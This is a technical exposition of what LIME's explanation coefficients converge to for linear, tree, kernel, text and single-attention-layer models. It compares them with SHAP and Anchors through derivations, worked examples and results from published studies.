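Logistic regression is additive in the log-odds but not in the probability, so if a user applies LIME to the probability, the coefficients depend somewhat on the other columns and on the bandwidth. Decision trees and Gaussian kernels generally aren't additive either, and need their own formulas.

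### Linear models

In a linear model, f_j(x) = λ_j x, where λ_j with a subscript is the slope for column j and not the ridge penalty. Let μ_b be the mean of the values that LIME draws in bin b. The result for additive models becomes

β_j^f = λ_j · (μ_b* − average of μ_b over the other bins).

The coefficient is proportional to the slope. The factor in brackets depends on the instance's bin and the training data, but not on the model.

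Suppose the training data is uniform on [−10, 10], LIME uses four bins, and the model has a slope of 1. The bins are −10 to −5, −5 to 0, 0 to 5 and 5 to 10, and their means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An instance just above 0 falls in the bin with mean 2.5. The other three means average −0.83, so the coefficient is 2.5 + 0.83 = 3.33. The table gives the coefficients for other instances, alongside the SHAP values for the same column.

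| Value of the instance | Mean of its bin | Average of the other bins | LIME's coefficient | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | −7.5 | 2.5 | −10 | −9 |
| −0.1 | −2.5 | 0.83 | −3.33 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | −0.83 | 3.33 | 0.1 |
| 4.9 | 2.5 | −0.83 | 3.33 | 4.9 |
| 5.1 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 9.9 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 10 | 9.9 |

SHAP is the main alternative to LIME. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It reveals the instance's features one at a time, records how much each changes the model's expected output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature j is λ_j(ξ_j − E[x_j]), as Aas, Jullum and Løland prove in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019). Revealing feature j replaces its mean E[x_j] with its actual value ξ_j,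 which changes the expected output by this amount. The change doesn't depend on which features are already known, so averaging over the orders gives the same value.

LIME's coefficient is the slope times the difference between the bin's mean and the average of the other bins. With p bins, that difference is p/(p − 1) times the difference between the bin's mean and the average of all the bins. SHAP also multiplies the slope by a difference from the average, but uses the instance's own value instead of the bin's mean. The factor p/(p − 1), which is 4/3 for four bins, arises because LIME leaves the instance's own bin out of the comparison. In the table, the SHAP values for the bin from 0 to 5 average 2.5, and 4/3 of that is LIME's coefficient, 3.33.

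The two methods differ most for instances near the average. SHAP assigns an attribution near zero to a value of 0.1, while LIME assigns it 3.33, the same as it assigns to a value of 4.9.

The bank's model from the worked example is also linear. Suppose the incomes that LIME draws average 23, 38, 57 and 108 in the four bins, and the ages 25, 34, 45 and 62. For the applicant with an income of 62 and an age of 31, the limit coefficients are

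- income: 0.004 × (57 − 56.33) = 0.003
- age: 0.002 × (34 − 44) = −0.020.

With six samples they were 0.099 and −0.101, so nearly all of what that small run showed was noise. The income coefficient in the limit is close to zero even though income affects the score, because the mean of the applicant's bin happens to be close to the average of the other three. (On the uniform data, cutting the range into five bins instead of four has the same effect on any instance in the middle bin.)

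The four possible income coefficients are −0.179, −0.099, 0.003 and 0.275, from the lowest bin to the highest. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) write in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* that users commonly read LIME's coefficients as approximate local marginal effects, meaning the change in the output for a small change in the feature. In the bank's model, the marginal effect of income is 0.004 per thousand for every applicant. An applicant with an income of 25 who reads −0.179 as a marginal effect would wrongly conclude that earning more lowers the score. The coefficient actually means that the model scores people in this bin about 0.18 lower, on average, than people in the other three. *Explaining the Explainer* also notes that binning removes the obvious link with the gradient.

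In the simulations described earlier, Garreau and von Luxburg gave the linear models arbitrary slopes and left the code's ridge penalty at its default of 1. LIME's coefficients still clustered around the values from this formula, which supports ignoring the penalty in the theory. In a separate test with a bandwidth of 10, a penalty of 1,000 visibly shrank the coefficients towards zero.

### Instances in the same bins get the same explanation

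For any model, LIME uses only the bins an instance falls into, not exact values such as income and age. It draws its samples from the same distribution whichever applicant it explains. The applicant's bins then determine which samples count as matching in each column, which determines the 0/1 features and the weights. Two instances that share a bin in every column therefore have the same limit explanation.

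An applicant aged 37 with an income of 46 and an applicant aged 30 with an income of 69 fall in the same age bin and the same income bin. The bank's model gives them scores of 0.358 and 0.436, but LIME would explain both scores with the same coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg tested whether points in the same bins get the same coefficients, using a kernel ridge regression on the wine data. They ran LIME with 1,000 samples on one wine and again on a random point from the same bins. The two sets of coefficients were indistinguishable apart from sampling noise.

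This makes explanations very stable inside a bin and unstable at its edges. If an applicant's income rises from 69.9 to 70.1, the score rises by 0.0008, but the limit coefficient for income jumps from 0.003 to 0.275. LIME puts a bin edge at 70 because a quarter of the training incomes lie above it; the model itself does not change there. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such jumps could explain why Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found in 2018 that LIME can give very different explanations for similar inputs. LIME prints the range of each bin in its explanation, so a user can see when a value lies close to an edge and rerun LIME with the value moved across it.

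Using more bins per column makes the jumps smaller. On the uniform data, the coefficient jumps by 6.67 at zero with four bins and by 0.2 with 100 bins. But with 100 bins, only one sample in a hundred matches the instance in a given column. The standard error of the coefficient is then more than four times as large as with four bins, for the same number of samples and residual error.

### Does the surrogate agree with the model at the instance?

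The surrogate's prediction for the instance ξ is the sum of the surrogate's coefficients, including the intercept, because every 0/1 feature equals 1 for that instance. This sum is the same for all instances in the same bins. If the model's output varies among them, the surrogate can't match it for all of them. So LIME lacks the property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, which requires the parts of an explanation to add up to the model's output f(ξ).

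For an additive model, the formulas above give the size of the gap. The intercept approaches the sum, over all columns, of the average of f_j outside the instance's bin. Each coefficient adds the difference between the average inside the bin and the average outside it, so the intercept plus the coefficients equals the model's average output over the box formed by the instance's bins. For the bank's model, this is 0.413 + 0.003 − 0.020 = 0.396. The applicant's actual score is 0.410, and the two applicants who share both bins have scores of 0.358 and 0.436.

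Even when the model is constant within every box, interactions between columns make LIME's linear fit differ from the model's output at the instance. Suppose a model returns 1 for applicants who fall into both of the instance's bins and 0 for everyone else. With two columns and ν = 1, the limit coefficients are 0.35 for each column and −0.13 for the intercept. Before rounding, they add up to 0.58, while the model's output at the instance is 1. The regression can only approximate this model, because a sum of separate column effects cannot reproduce a rule that requires both conditions.

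The code also reports the surrogate's R², the share of the weighted variance in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. The coefficients can change even when R² stays nearly the same. Patel trained a random forest on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then rounded the age column to a few values before the forest received it. With LIME's own binning switched off, the surrogate's R² hardly changed between these versions, even where the coefficients did.

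R² can be low even when the model is simple. For example, suppose a linear model has ten columns, each with slope 1 and training data uniform on [−10, 10]. At the default bandwidth, the limiting R² is about 0.07 for an instance that lies in an inner bin in every column, and about 0.59 for one that lies in an outer bin in every column. The surrogate fits poorly because it has only one 0/1 variable per column, and that variable has the same value at −7 and 7 when both fall outside the instance's bin.

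In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) measured the gap between LIME's surrogate and the model's output at the explained instance. They trained neural networks on 16 tabular datasets whose columns they had converted to binary features, using four quantile bins for most numerical columns. They then used LIME to explain ten instances from each dataset, with 5,000 samples and at most five nonzero coefficients per explanation. The surrogate differed from the network's output at the instance in all 160 cases. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average gap for a dataset ranged from 0.026, for medical charges, to 0.783, for Nomao, a dataset with 149 binary features. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the gap exceeded 1.0, more than half the distance between the two class labels.

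The networks in this experiment took the binary features as their inputs, so variation inside a bin can't have caused the gaps. They must come from interactions between features and from the limit of five coefficients. The gaps on classification tasks are large partly because the networks returned only a label, −1 or 1, and a linear surrogate fits such a jump badly. Users who give LIME a probability instead would probably see smaller gaps.

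Koriche and colleagues propose two methods that force the surrogate to equal f(ξ) at ξ, one exact and one faster but approximate. This constraint usually makes the surrogate fit the surrounding samples less well. On Nomao, their exact method had an average error of 0.224 over the samples, compared with 0.190 for LIME. They halve the differences before squaring them, so a wrong label counts as an error of 1. Across the 160 cases, the more LIME improved on the constrained fit, the further its surrogate tended to be from the model's output at the instance, with a correlation of 0.92.

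To decide which kind of error matters more, they took inputs that receive the same surrogate value as the instance and measured how much the network's output for those inputs differs from f(ξ). LIME did worse than the exact method on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the last, with an error 1.3 times as large at the median. Their methods were designed with this measure in mind, so the comparison favours them. But the measure does match one way people use explanations, which is to assume that similar cases would get a similar answer.

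Koriche and colleagues also varied the number of samples from 100 to 100,000 on four of the datasets. LIME's error on this measure stayed roughly flat. Both constrained methods had a lower error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000.

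## What does LIME report for trees and kernel models?

Decision trees and Gaussian-kernel models let columns interact, so the formula for additive models doesn't cover them. A tree returns one value in each leaf, and a leaf is a box such as "income above 45 and age below 38". The indicator of a box, which is 1 inside the box and 0 outside it, is a product of one 0/1 function per column. A Gaussian kernel is also a product of one function per column, because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. Trees, forests and kernel regressors are weighted sums of such products. LIME's explanation of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the individual explanations, so its explanation of any of these models follows from what it reports for a single product.

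### Products of one-column functions

Let f(x) = f_1(x_1) × … × f_d(x_d). As in the additive case, M_k(b) is the average of f_k in bin b, R_k is the sum of these averages over the bins other than the instance's bin b_k*, and w is the weight factor for a mismatched column. The weighted average of f_k over all samples is

V_k = (M_k(b_k*) + wR_k) / (1 + (p − 1)w).

The columns stay independent after weighting, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. The two averages whose difference gives the coefficient of column j therefore both contain V_k for every other column, and

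β_j^f = (M_j(b_j*) − R_j/(p − 1)) × ∏_{k≠j} V_k.

This is a rearrangement of Proposition 5 in Garreau and von Luxburg's second paper. The bracket is the coefficient that column j would have in an additive model, and the other columns only rescale it. If none of the functions is ever negative, as with boxes and bumps, the rescaling can't change the sign. The sign of income's coefficient then depends only on the instance's income bin.

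### The explanation of a single box

Take a box A that lies within one bin in every column. Its relative importance I(A) is the probability that a sample drawn from those bins lands inside the box. If the box fills its bins completely, I(A) = 1. If it covers half the values that LIME draws in each of two columns, I(A) = 1/4. The bin distance δ between the instance and the box is the number of columns in which they lie in different bins. With pc = 1 + (p − 1)w, Garreau and von Luxburg's Proposition 6 comes down to two cases:

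- if the instance and the box share a bin in column j, β_j = I(A) · w^δ / (pc)^(d−1), which is positive;
- if they don't, β_j = −I(A) · w^(δ−1) / ((p − 1)(pc)^(d−1)), which is negative.

Suppose the bank's model returns 1 for applicants with an income between 45 and 70 and an age between 52 and 80, and 0 for everyone else. These ranges are the third income bin and the fourth age bin from the earlier example. With four bins per column and ν = 1, w is 0.607 and pc is 2.820.

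| Applicant | Shares a bin with the box in | δ | Model's output | Income coefficient | Age coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| income 62, age 60 | both columns | 0 | 1 | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| income 62, age 51 | income only | 1 | 0 | 0.215 | −0.118 |
| income 62, age 22 | income only | 1 | 0 | 0.215 | −0.118 |
| income 20, age 22 | neither column | 2 | 0 | −0.072 | −0.072 |

The first and last rows are reasonable. LIME gives both features positive coefficients for an applicant inside the box, and small negative coefficients for an applicant who falls outside it on both features.

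The model returns 0 for everyone close in age to the 22-year-old with an income of 62, so changing this applicant's income alone could not change the output. LIME still gives income a coefficient of 0.215, which is 61% of the income coefficient for an applicant inside the box. The 51-year-old gets the same explanation, although turning 52 would change the model's output from 0 to 1. The bin distance is 1 for both applicants because it counts mismatched columns and ignores how far apart the bins are.

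Garreau and von Luxburg call such results undesired artifacts that may mislead users. The criticism is fair if the explanation is meant to describe the model near the instance. On another reading, the positive coefficient is correct, because the applicant's income meets the model's income condition and, among applicants of all ages, the model's output is higher in that income bin than outside it. SHAP, which also compares the instance with the whole population, gives income a positive value too. If each bin holds a quarter of the population and the columns are independent, the SHAP values for the 22-year-old are 0.094 for income and −0.156 for age.

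### Rules with several conditions

Business systems often apply explicit rules of this form. In *SMACE*, Lopardo, Garreau and colleagues (2021) tested default LIME on a rule that returns 1 if x_1 ≤ 0.5, x_2 ≥ 0.6 and x_3 ≥ 0.2, with data spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the instance (0.6, 0.1, 0.4), which violates the first two conditions, LIME's coefficients were −0.21, −0.21 and 0.04. The product formula gives −0.20, −0.20 and 0.05.

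Lopardo and colleagues object that the first value is much closer to its cutoff than the second and should get a larger coefficient. They blame LIME for sampling away from the boundary. But if every sample fell on one side of the boundary, the model's output would be constant and all three coefficients would be zero. The main theorem for tabular data suggests a different reason. When the model returns 0 for every sample in the instance's bin of column j, E[π z_j f(x)] is zero and the coefficient reduces to

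β_j^f = −c^(−d) · pc/(pc − 1) · E[π f(x)].

The right-hand side doesn't depend on j, so all columns in this position get the same coefficient, however near or far the cutoffs are and however strict the conditions. The result doesn't require f to be a product. When Lopardo and colleagues took a similar rule and added conditions on the outputs of two linear models, LIME again gave the two violated columns identical values, −0.19 each. SHAP also gave those columns identical values in both tests.

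A second instance, (0.51, 0.60, 0.20), violates only the first condition and sits exactly on the other two cutoffs. LIME gave x_3 a coefficient of −0.20, although 0.20 satisfies x_3 ≥ 0.2. The bin containing 0.20 runs from 0 to about 0.25, and only about 12% of the values LIME draws from it satisfy the condition, while all the values drawn from the other three bins do. A user who took the negative sign to mean that this instance fails the condition would be wrong.

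Lopardo and colleagues propose a method, SMACE, that uses the known rules to measure each feature's distance from its cutoff. They compared the methods by shifting the features with negative scores and checking whether the decision changed. SMACE did better than LIME on a cancer-treatment system with 30 continuous features, but their error bars overlapped on a customer-retention system with many categorical features. SMACE requires known rules, so it can't replace LIME for a fully black-box model.

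### Trees and forests

A leaf usually spans several bins, and its boundary may fall inside a bin. The product formula still applies, with M_k(b) now the share of the values drawn in bin b that fall within the leaf's range for column k. If the path to the leaf never tests column k, M_k(b) is 1 in every bin, so V_k is 1 and the column gets a coefficient of zero from that leaf. The tree's explanation is the sum of the leaf explanations, each multiplied by the leaf's value.

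Suppose a tree with three leaves returns 0.2 for incomes below 45. For higher incomes, it returns 0.6 below the age of 38 and 0.9 from 38 upwards. For the applicant with an income of 62 and an age of 31, the three leaves contribute −0.133, 0.228 and 0.258 to the income coefficient, for a total of 0.353. The first leaf contributes nothing to the age coefficient, and the other two contribute 0.228 and −0.342, for a total of −0.114.

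A second applicant is also 31 but has an income of 20. The tree returns 0.2 for this applicant without testing age, yet LIME's age coefficient is −0.086, three quarters of the first applicant's. An exact comparison of age bins at each applicant's own income would give −0.2 for the first applicant, since 0.6 is 0.2 below the average of the other three bins, and 0 for the second. LIME's coefficient is a weighted average of these two values, with weights of 57% and 43% for the first applicant and 43% and 57% for the second.

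The mixing gets stronger when the data has more columns, even if the tree doesn't use them, because the default bandwidth grows with the number of columns. With ten columns, the two age coefficients are −0.102 and −0.098, so LIME reports practically the same effect of age for an applicant for whom age matters and one for whom it doesn't.

Garreau and von Luxburg checked the theory on depth-3 trees grown with CART, the standard tree-growing algorithm, and LIME's coefficients agreed with the formula. A tree of that depth has at most eight leaves, each defined by splits on at most three columns. The artifact can arise only if leaves combine at least two columns, so it doesn't occur in forests or boosted models built from single-split trees, which are additive.

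In Patel's census experiment, the linear surrogate fit the forest with a median R² of about 0.62 using LIME's default quartile bins and 0.545 without bins. A typical default explanation therefore failed to account for more than a third of the weighted variance in the forest's output. The two settings draw their samples differently, so the higher figure doesn't prove that bins make the explanation more faithful.

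### Gaussian kernels

A Gaussian-kernel regressor adds up bumps centred on training points: f(x) = Σ_i α_i exp(−‖x − ζ_i‖² / (2γ²)), where ζ_i is a centre, γ is the width of the bumps and the numbers α_i, learned in training, can be positive or negative. Kernel ridge regression is one example. Each bump needs only its average M(b) in each bin of each column. If LIME draws values in a bin from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this average is

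M(b) = γ/√(γ² + σ²) · exp(−(μ − ζ)² / (2(γ² + σ²))) · T,

where ζ is the centre's coordinate in that column and T corrects for cutting the Gaussian off at the bin's edges. A box has a sharp edge, while M(b) for a bump falls off smoothly over neighbouring bins. Once the bump is narrower than a bin, the two behave much alike.

Garreau and von Luxburg illustrate the artifact with LIME explanations of a bump function at three instances, and with Gaussian kernels on a grid of ten bins per feature. Suppose two features are spread evenly between 0 and 10, each with ten bins, and a bump with γ = 0.5 is centred at (4.5, 4.5). With ν = 1, the formula gives the following coefficients.

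| Instance | Model's output | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.5, 4.5) | 1 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| (4.5, 6.5) | 0.0003 | 0.102 | −0.024 |
| (4.5, 9.5) | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.102 | −0.024 |
| (9.5, 9.5) | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | −0.017 | −0.017 |

At (4.5, 9.5) the function is practically flat, but feature 1 still gets two thirds of the coefficient it has at the top of the bump. Moving the instance from 6.5 to 9.5 in feature 2 makes no visible difference. The finer grid narrows the strip where the artifact occurs but doesn't remove the artifact. Feature 1 has a positive coefficient only in the bump's own bin and the two next to it.

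For a full regressor, every bump contributes to every explanation. A training point at the far end of the data contributes as much as one two bins away if both mismatch the instance in the same columns. Bumps with positive and negative α_i can cancel, so the total artifact may be smaller or larger than that of any single bump.

### Would more columns or different weights help?

Garreau and von Luxburg qualify their criticism by noting that such alignments are rarer in high dimension and by suggesting that weights based on the raw distance between the values might reduce the problem.

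The first point holds only in a limited sense. With quartile bins, a random instance shares a bin with a given box in a given column one time in four, whatever the number of columns. If the box is bounded in ten independent columns, the chance of at least one match is 94%, though a match in most of the columns at once becomes rare. The factor (pc)^(d−1) does shrink the coefficients, to less than 0.00001 with ten columns at the default bandwidth, but they are also this small for an instance inside the box, where the model returns 1. For an instance that matches in one column and misses in nine, the matching column's coefficient is still about half what it is for an instance inside the box. In a shallow tree, each leaf is bounded in only a few columns, so adding columns that the tree ignores makes the artifact worse, as in the example with three leaves.

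*Explaining the Explainer* analysed raw-distance weights. These are still a product with one factor per column, so the same kind of calculation gives their effect on the artifact. In an example with ν = 1 and two evenly spread features, each with standard deviation 1 and four bins, the instance is in the middle of the lowest bin in both features. The box fills the instance's bin in feature 1 and lies some number of bins away in feature 2.

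| Bins between instance and box in feature 2 | Coefficient of feature 1, default weights | Coefficient of feature 1, raw-distance weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same bin) | 0.355 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.215 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.215 | 0.02 |

So the suggestion works in this case, because the undeserved credit nearly vanishes when the box is far away. It works much less well at the default bandwidth for ten columns, where feature 1 still gets more than half as much credit from a box three bins away as from one in the same bin. The weights therefore have to be narrow as well as based on raw distance.

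An older experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) trained a random forest on two interlocking half-moons of points and drew LIME's surrogates for three scattered instances as straight lines in the original feature space. The lines had similar slopes, close to the overall direction of the boundary between the classes, even where the nearest stretch of boundary ran in quite a different direction. Binning can't explain this result, because the surrogates were linear in the original features.

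They then measured how well the surrogate agreed with the classifier in a small sphere around each instance, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Tuning the kernel width for each dataset raised the average from 0.89 to 0.96 on the half-moons, but made little difference on four real datasets. The average rose from 0.86 to 0.87, from 0.67 to 0.70 and from 0.64 to 0.67 on three of them, and fell from 0.85 to 0.83 on the fourth. When Laugel and colleagues instead drew the samples around the nearest point where the classifier's prediction changes, the scores on those four datasets rose to between 0.79 and 0.98.

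## What does LIME compute on text?

The tabular formulas rely on LIME drawing each column independently, but LIME does not draw words independently. Mardaoui and Garreau derive the limit explanation for text, using the default weights in LIME's code.

### Why deleting words makes the analysis harder

To sample from a document with d distinct words, LIME first draws the number of words to delete, uniformly from 1 to d. A sample that still contains a given word has therefore probably lost fewer words than average, so other words are more likely to remain too. In a long document, a given word remains in about half of the samples and a given pair in about a third, compared with a quarter for the pair if deletions were independent. The correlation between any two word features is then about 1/3. In general, p given words all remain with probability (d − p)/((p + 1)d), which is about 1/(p + 1)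 when d is large.

The second difficulty is the model's input. Mardaoui and Garreau study models that receive a document as a normalised TF-IDF vector (term frequency times inverse document frequency), which has one entry per dictionary word:

φ(x)_j = m_j v_j / √(Σ_k m_k² v_k²), with v_j = log((N + 1)/(N_j + 1)) + 1.

Here m_j is the number of times word j occurs in the document, N is the number of documents in a reference collection, and N_j is the number of those documents that contain the word. Values are higher for words that occur often in the document and lower for words that occur in many documents of the collection. Dividing by the square root scales the vector to length 1, so deleting one word changes the entries of all the others. If four words have equal products m_j v_j, each has the value 0.5. After one is deleted, the other three rise to 0.58, and if only one word remains,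 its value is 1.

### The limit explanation

The formula uses the average weight of samples that contain p given words,

α_p = E[π z_1 ⋯ z_p] = (1/d) Σ_{s=1}^{d} ψ(s/d) · ∏_{k=0}^{p−1} (d − s − k)/(d − k),

where ψ(s/d) is the weight of a sample with s deletions. The α coefficients depend only on d and the bandwidth. Three of them determine the inverse of Σ:

- c_d = (d − 1)α_0α_2 − dα_1² + α_0α_1
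- σ_1 = −α_1
- σ_2 = ((d − 2)α_0α_2 − (d − 1)α_1² + α_0α_1) / (α_1 − α_2)
- σ_3 = (α_1² − α_0α_2) / (α_1 − α_2).

Writing f(x) for the model's output on document x, with the TF-IDF step included, Proposition 2 gives the coefficient of word j as

β_j^f = (1/c_d) { σ_1 E[π f(x)] + σ_2 E[π z_j f(x)] + σ_3 Σ_{k≠j} E[π z_k f(x)] }.

The tabular formula has no counterpart to the last term. On text, the coefficient of one word involves the averages for all the others.

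The formula becomes much simpler if one compares two words. Since σ_2 − σ_3 = c_d/(α_1 − α_2), most terms cancel in the difference:

β_j^f − β_k^f = (E[π z_j f(x)] − E[π z_k f(x)]) / (α_1 − α_2).

Samples that contain both words add the same amount to both expectations, so they cancel. The denominator is the average weight of samples that contain one word and lack another. The difference between the coefficients of words j and k is therefore the model's weighted average output over samples that contain j but not k, minus its weighted average output over samples that contain k but not j. This holds for any bounded model, at any bandwidth and document length.

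For a single coefficient, Mardaoui and Garreau simplify the formula by letting the bandwidth grow without limit. Up to terms of order 1/d,

β_j^f ≈ 3 { E[f(x) | word j present] − (1/d) Σ_k E[f(x) | word k present] }.

LIME compares the model's mean output when word j is present with its typical mean output when another word is present. The factor of 3 corrects for the correlation between words. If the model returns 1 whenever "good" is present and 0 otherwise, its mean output is 1 over samples with "good" and 2/3 over samples with any other given word, so the coefficient of "good" is 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1. The other words get a coefficient of 0. For this model, both coefficients are exact at every bandwidth.

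The default bandwidth is too small for this interpretation to be exact. In one review, the coefficient of the word "came" changes sign as the bandwidth grows.

### Rules that need several words

Suppose a model returns 1 when p given words are all present and 0 otherwise. To find the gap between the coefficient of a word j in the rule and a word k outside it, apply the comparison above. The model never returns 1 on samples that lack j. On samples with j but not k, it returns 1 if the other p − 1 words of the rule also remain. The gap is the weighted probability of that event, (α_p − α_{p+1})/(α_1 − α_2), and with unlimited bandwidth it equals

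6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2)).

Mardaoui and Garreau derive this value as an approximation for long documents, but in the large-bandwidth limit it is exact for any length. The corresponding expression for images is 1/2^(p−1). Words outside the rule get coefficients close to zero, so the gap nearly equals the coefficient of each word in the rule. The table compares it with the SHAP value, which is 1/p if SHAP also removes words by deleting them.

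| Words in the rule | LIME, unlimited bandwidth | LIME, default bandwidth, long document | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

When a classifier is a rule that requires certain words to be present, LIME gives each of those words the same coefficient, however often it occurs, because LIME deletes every occurrence of a word at once. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) contrasts this with Anchors, which looks for the smallest set of words whose presence nearly guarantees the prediction. The paper tests both methods on a rule that requires "very" and "good". When "very" occurred five times in a review instead of four, it disappeared from Anchors' explanation, although the rule only checks whether the word is present. Anchors removes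 occurrences one by one, so with five, at least one almost always remains.

Tabular LIME gives a limit coefficient of exactly zero to any column the model ignores. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove the same for words, and their formula for rules shows that it is false. When the model is a two-word rule and the bandwidth is unlimited, LIME gives every other word in the document a coefficient of −1/(d(d − 1)), where d is the number of distinct words. With 35 distinct words, this is about −0.0008, which is far too small to matter in practice. The coefficient is not zero because LIME always deletes at least one word. If LIME deleted zero words as often as any other number, ignored words would get exactly zero with unlimited bandwidth.

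### A small decision tree

Mardaoui and Garreau's main example is a tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". With z_1, z_2 and z_3 for the three words, the tree is

z_1 + (1 − z_1) z_2 z_3 = z_1 + z_2 z_3 − z_1 z_2 z_3,

a sum of three rules with one, two and three words. Explanations add up, so for a review that contains all three words the large-bandwidth coefficients are

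- "food": 1 − 0.3 = 0.7
- "about" and "everything": 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each.

At the default bandwidth, in a review with 35 distinct words, LIME gives "food" a coefficient of about 0.56 and each of the other two words about 0.20. This order makes sense because "food" is enough by itself, while the other two words have an effect only together. SHAP gives the same order, with 0.67 for "food" and 0.17 for each of the others.

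Deleting any one of the three words from the full review leaves the output at 1, so the coefficient of 0.56 for "food" is not the drop in the output after deleting that word. The coefficients are positive because LIME also queries the model on samples that have lost many words, where "food" is often the only remaining reason the model outputs 1.

To check the theory, Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, using 5,000 samples per run and the default bandwidth. The coefficients clustered around the values the theory predicted. The theory's predictions also held for a larger tree and for bandwidths of 0.05 and 0.35. With only 50 samples, the explanations varied greatly from run to run.

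### Linear models and the factor 1.36

Many simple text classifiers compute a weighted sum of TF-IDF values, f(x) = Σ_j λ_j φ(x)_j, where λ_j is the model's coefficient for word j. This is linear in φ but not in the 0/1 features, because each deletion raises the values of the remaining words. Mardaoui and Garreau's result is that LIME's coefficient is approximately

β_j^f ≈ 1.36 · λ_j · φ(ξ)_j.

Apart from the factor 1.36, this is the word's actual contribution to the model's output on the original document.

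To derive it, let H_S be the deleted words' share of the squared length of the original TF-IDF vector. A word that remains then has the value φ(ξ)_j / √(1 − H_S). Take the model that simply returns φ(x)_j. The large-bandwidth formula turns into

β_j ≈ (3E_j − 2E_jk) φ(ξ)_j,

where E_j is the average of 1/√(1 − H_S) over samples that contain word j, and E_jk is its average over samples that contain both j and another typical word k. The 2 is 3 × 2/3, since word j remains in two thirds of the samples that contain k. If the document is long and no single word dominates the vector, H_S averages 1/3 over samples with one given word and 1/4 over samples with two. Mardaoui and Garreau then replace the average of 1/√(1 − H_S) by its value at the average H_S. This gives E_j ≈ 1/√(2/3) ≈ 1.22 and E_jk ≈ 1/√(3/4) ≈ 1.15, and 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36.

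That last replacement noticeably changes the result. In a long document whose words all have equal TF-IDF values, the exact averages are 4/3 and 6/5, and the factor is 1.6 with unlimited bandwidth. At the default bandwidth, the same exact calculation gives 1.31. The two approximations therefore shift the factor in opposite directions and nearly cancel. This probably explains why the formula closely matched LIME's output in a test on a Yelp review with 29 distinct words, again with 100 runs of 5,000 samples. The match surprised Mardaoui and Garreau, because they had assumed a large bandwidth but ran LIME with the default. At a bandwidth of 0.05, the formula overestimated the size of the coefficients, and they suspect that both the large-bandwidth assumption and the ridge penalty contributed. The bandwidth assumption certainly did, because the factor for a long document falls to about 1.06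 at that bandwidth.

The formula also drops terms of order 1/d, which can add up over d words. If all the λ_j are equal and all the words have equal TF-IDF values, the model's output is proportional to the square root of the number of words left, and with unlimited bandwidth the factor is 0.8 instead of 1.6. In the Yelp test, Mardaoui and Garreau drew the λ_j from a Gaussian distribution, so positive and negative terms largely cancelled. A sentiment classifier also has coefficients of both signs, but the formula would not fit a model well if nearly all its coefficients had the same sign.

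Lopardo and Garreau compared the words that LIME and Anchors selected for logistic models on three sets of reviews with the words that have the largest λ_j φ(ξ)_j. LIME agreed with this true ranking better than Anchors, whose average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.67 for restaurant reviews, 0.29 for Yelp and 0.22 for IMDB film reviews.

### A classifier with one layer of attention

Current language models are transformers, which combine information from different words through attention. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, extend the theory to a classifier with a single attention layer. With one attention head, its output is a weighted average over the positions t in the text,

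f(x) = Σ_t a_t u_t, with a_t = e^(s_t) / Σ_r e^(s_r).

The score u_t measures how far the token at position t moves the output up or down. The attention weight a_t depends on s_t, which measures how well the token matches the head's query. With several heads, the model averages their outputs.

In this setting LIME does not shorten the text but puts a placeholder token, "unknown", in place of each deleted word. Let a_t° and u_t° be the attention weight and score at position t when the placeholder stands at every position. If every word occurs once and the document is long but fills only a small part of the model's input window, the limit coefficient of the word at position t is approximately

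β_t ≈ a_t u_t − a_t° u_t°.

LIME thus reports the word's contribution minus the placeholder's contribution at the same position.

The published theorem has an extra factor of 3/2 that should not be there. If the model attends equally to all positions, its output is exactly linear in the 0/1 features, so least squares recovers the difference above without this factor. The error arises because the proof treats the number of deletions as uniformly distributed among samples that contain a given word, although those samples have fewer deletions on average. It doesn't affect the ranking of the words, because the factor is the same for all of them.

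Lopardo and colleagues nevertheless found that their formula, with the 3/2, closely matched five runs of LIME on a film review. The review had 99 tokens in a window of 256, so it was not short in the theorem's sense. If the placeholder and the empty positions attract little attention, deleting some words raises the attention on the others, as in the TF-IDF case, which increases the coefficients. If they attract none, the factor for a long document with evenly spread attention would be about 1.8 at the default bandwidth. The trained classifier may have been somewhere in between. Over the whole test set, the average distance between LIME's coefficient vector and the formula was 0.808, which is hard to judge without knowing the typical length of those vectors.

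Some researchers use the attention weights themselves as explanations. These are never negative, and they ignore the scores, so a word can have a high attention weight and no effect on the output. Gradients do take the scores into account. A common version, gradient times input, multiplies the gradient by the word's embedding, and for this model with one head it equals

a_t [u_t + (u_t − f(x)) s_t].

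It shares the term a_t u_t with LIME. Its second term describes how a small change in the word would shift attention towards or away from that word, whereas LIME compares the word with the placeholder.

For example, take a window of 256 positions that contains "superb" (s = 2, u = 3), "film" (s = 2, u = 0) and "dull" (s = 1, u = −3). Every other position has s = 0 and u = 0, as does the placeholder.

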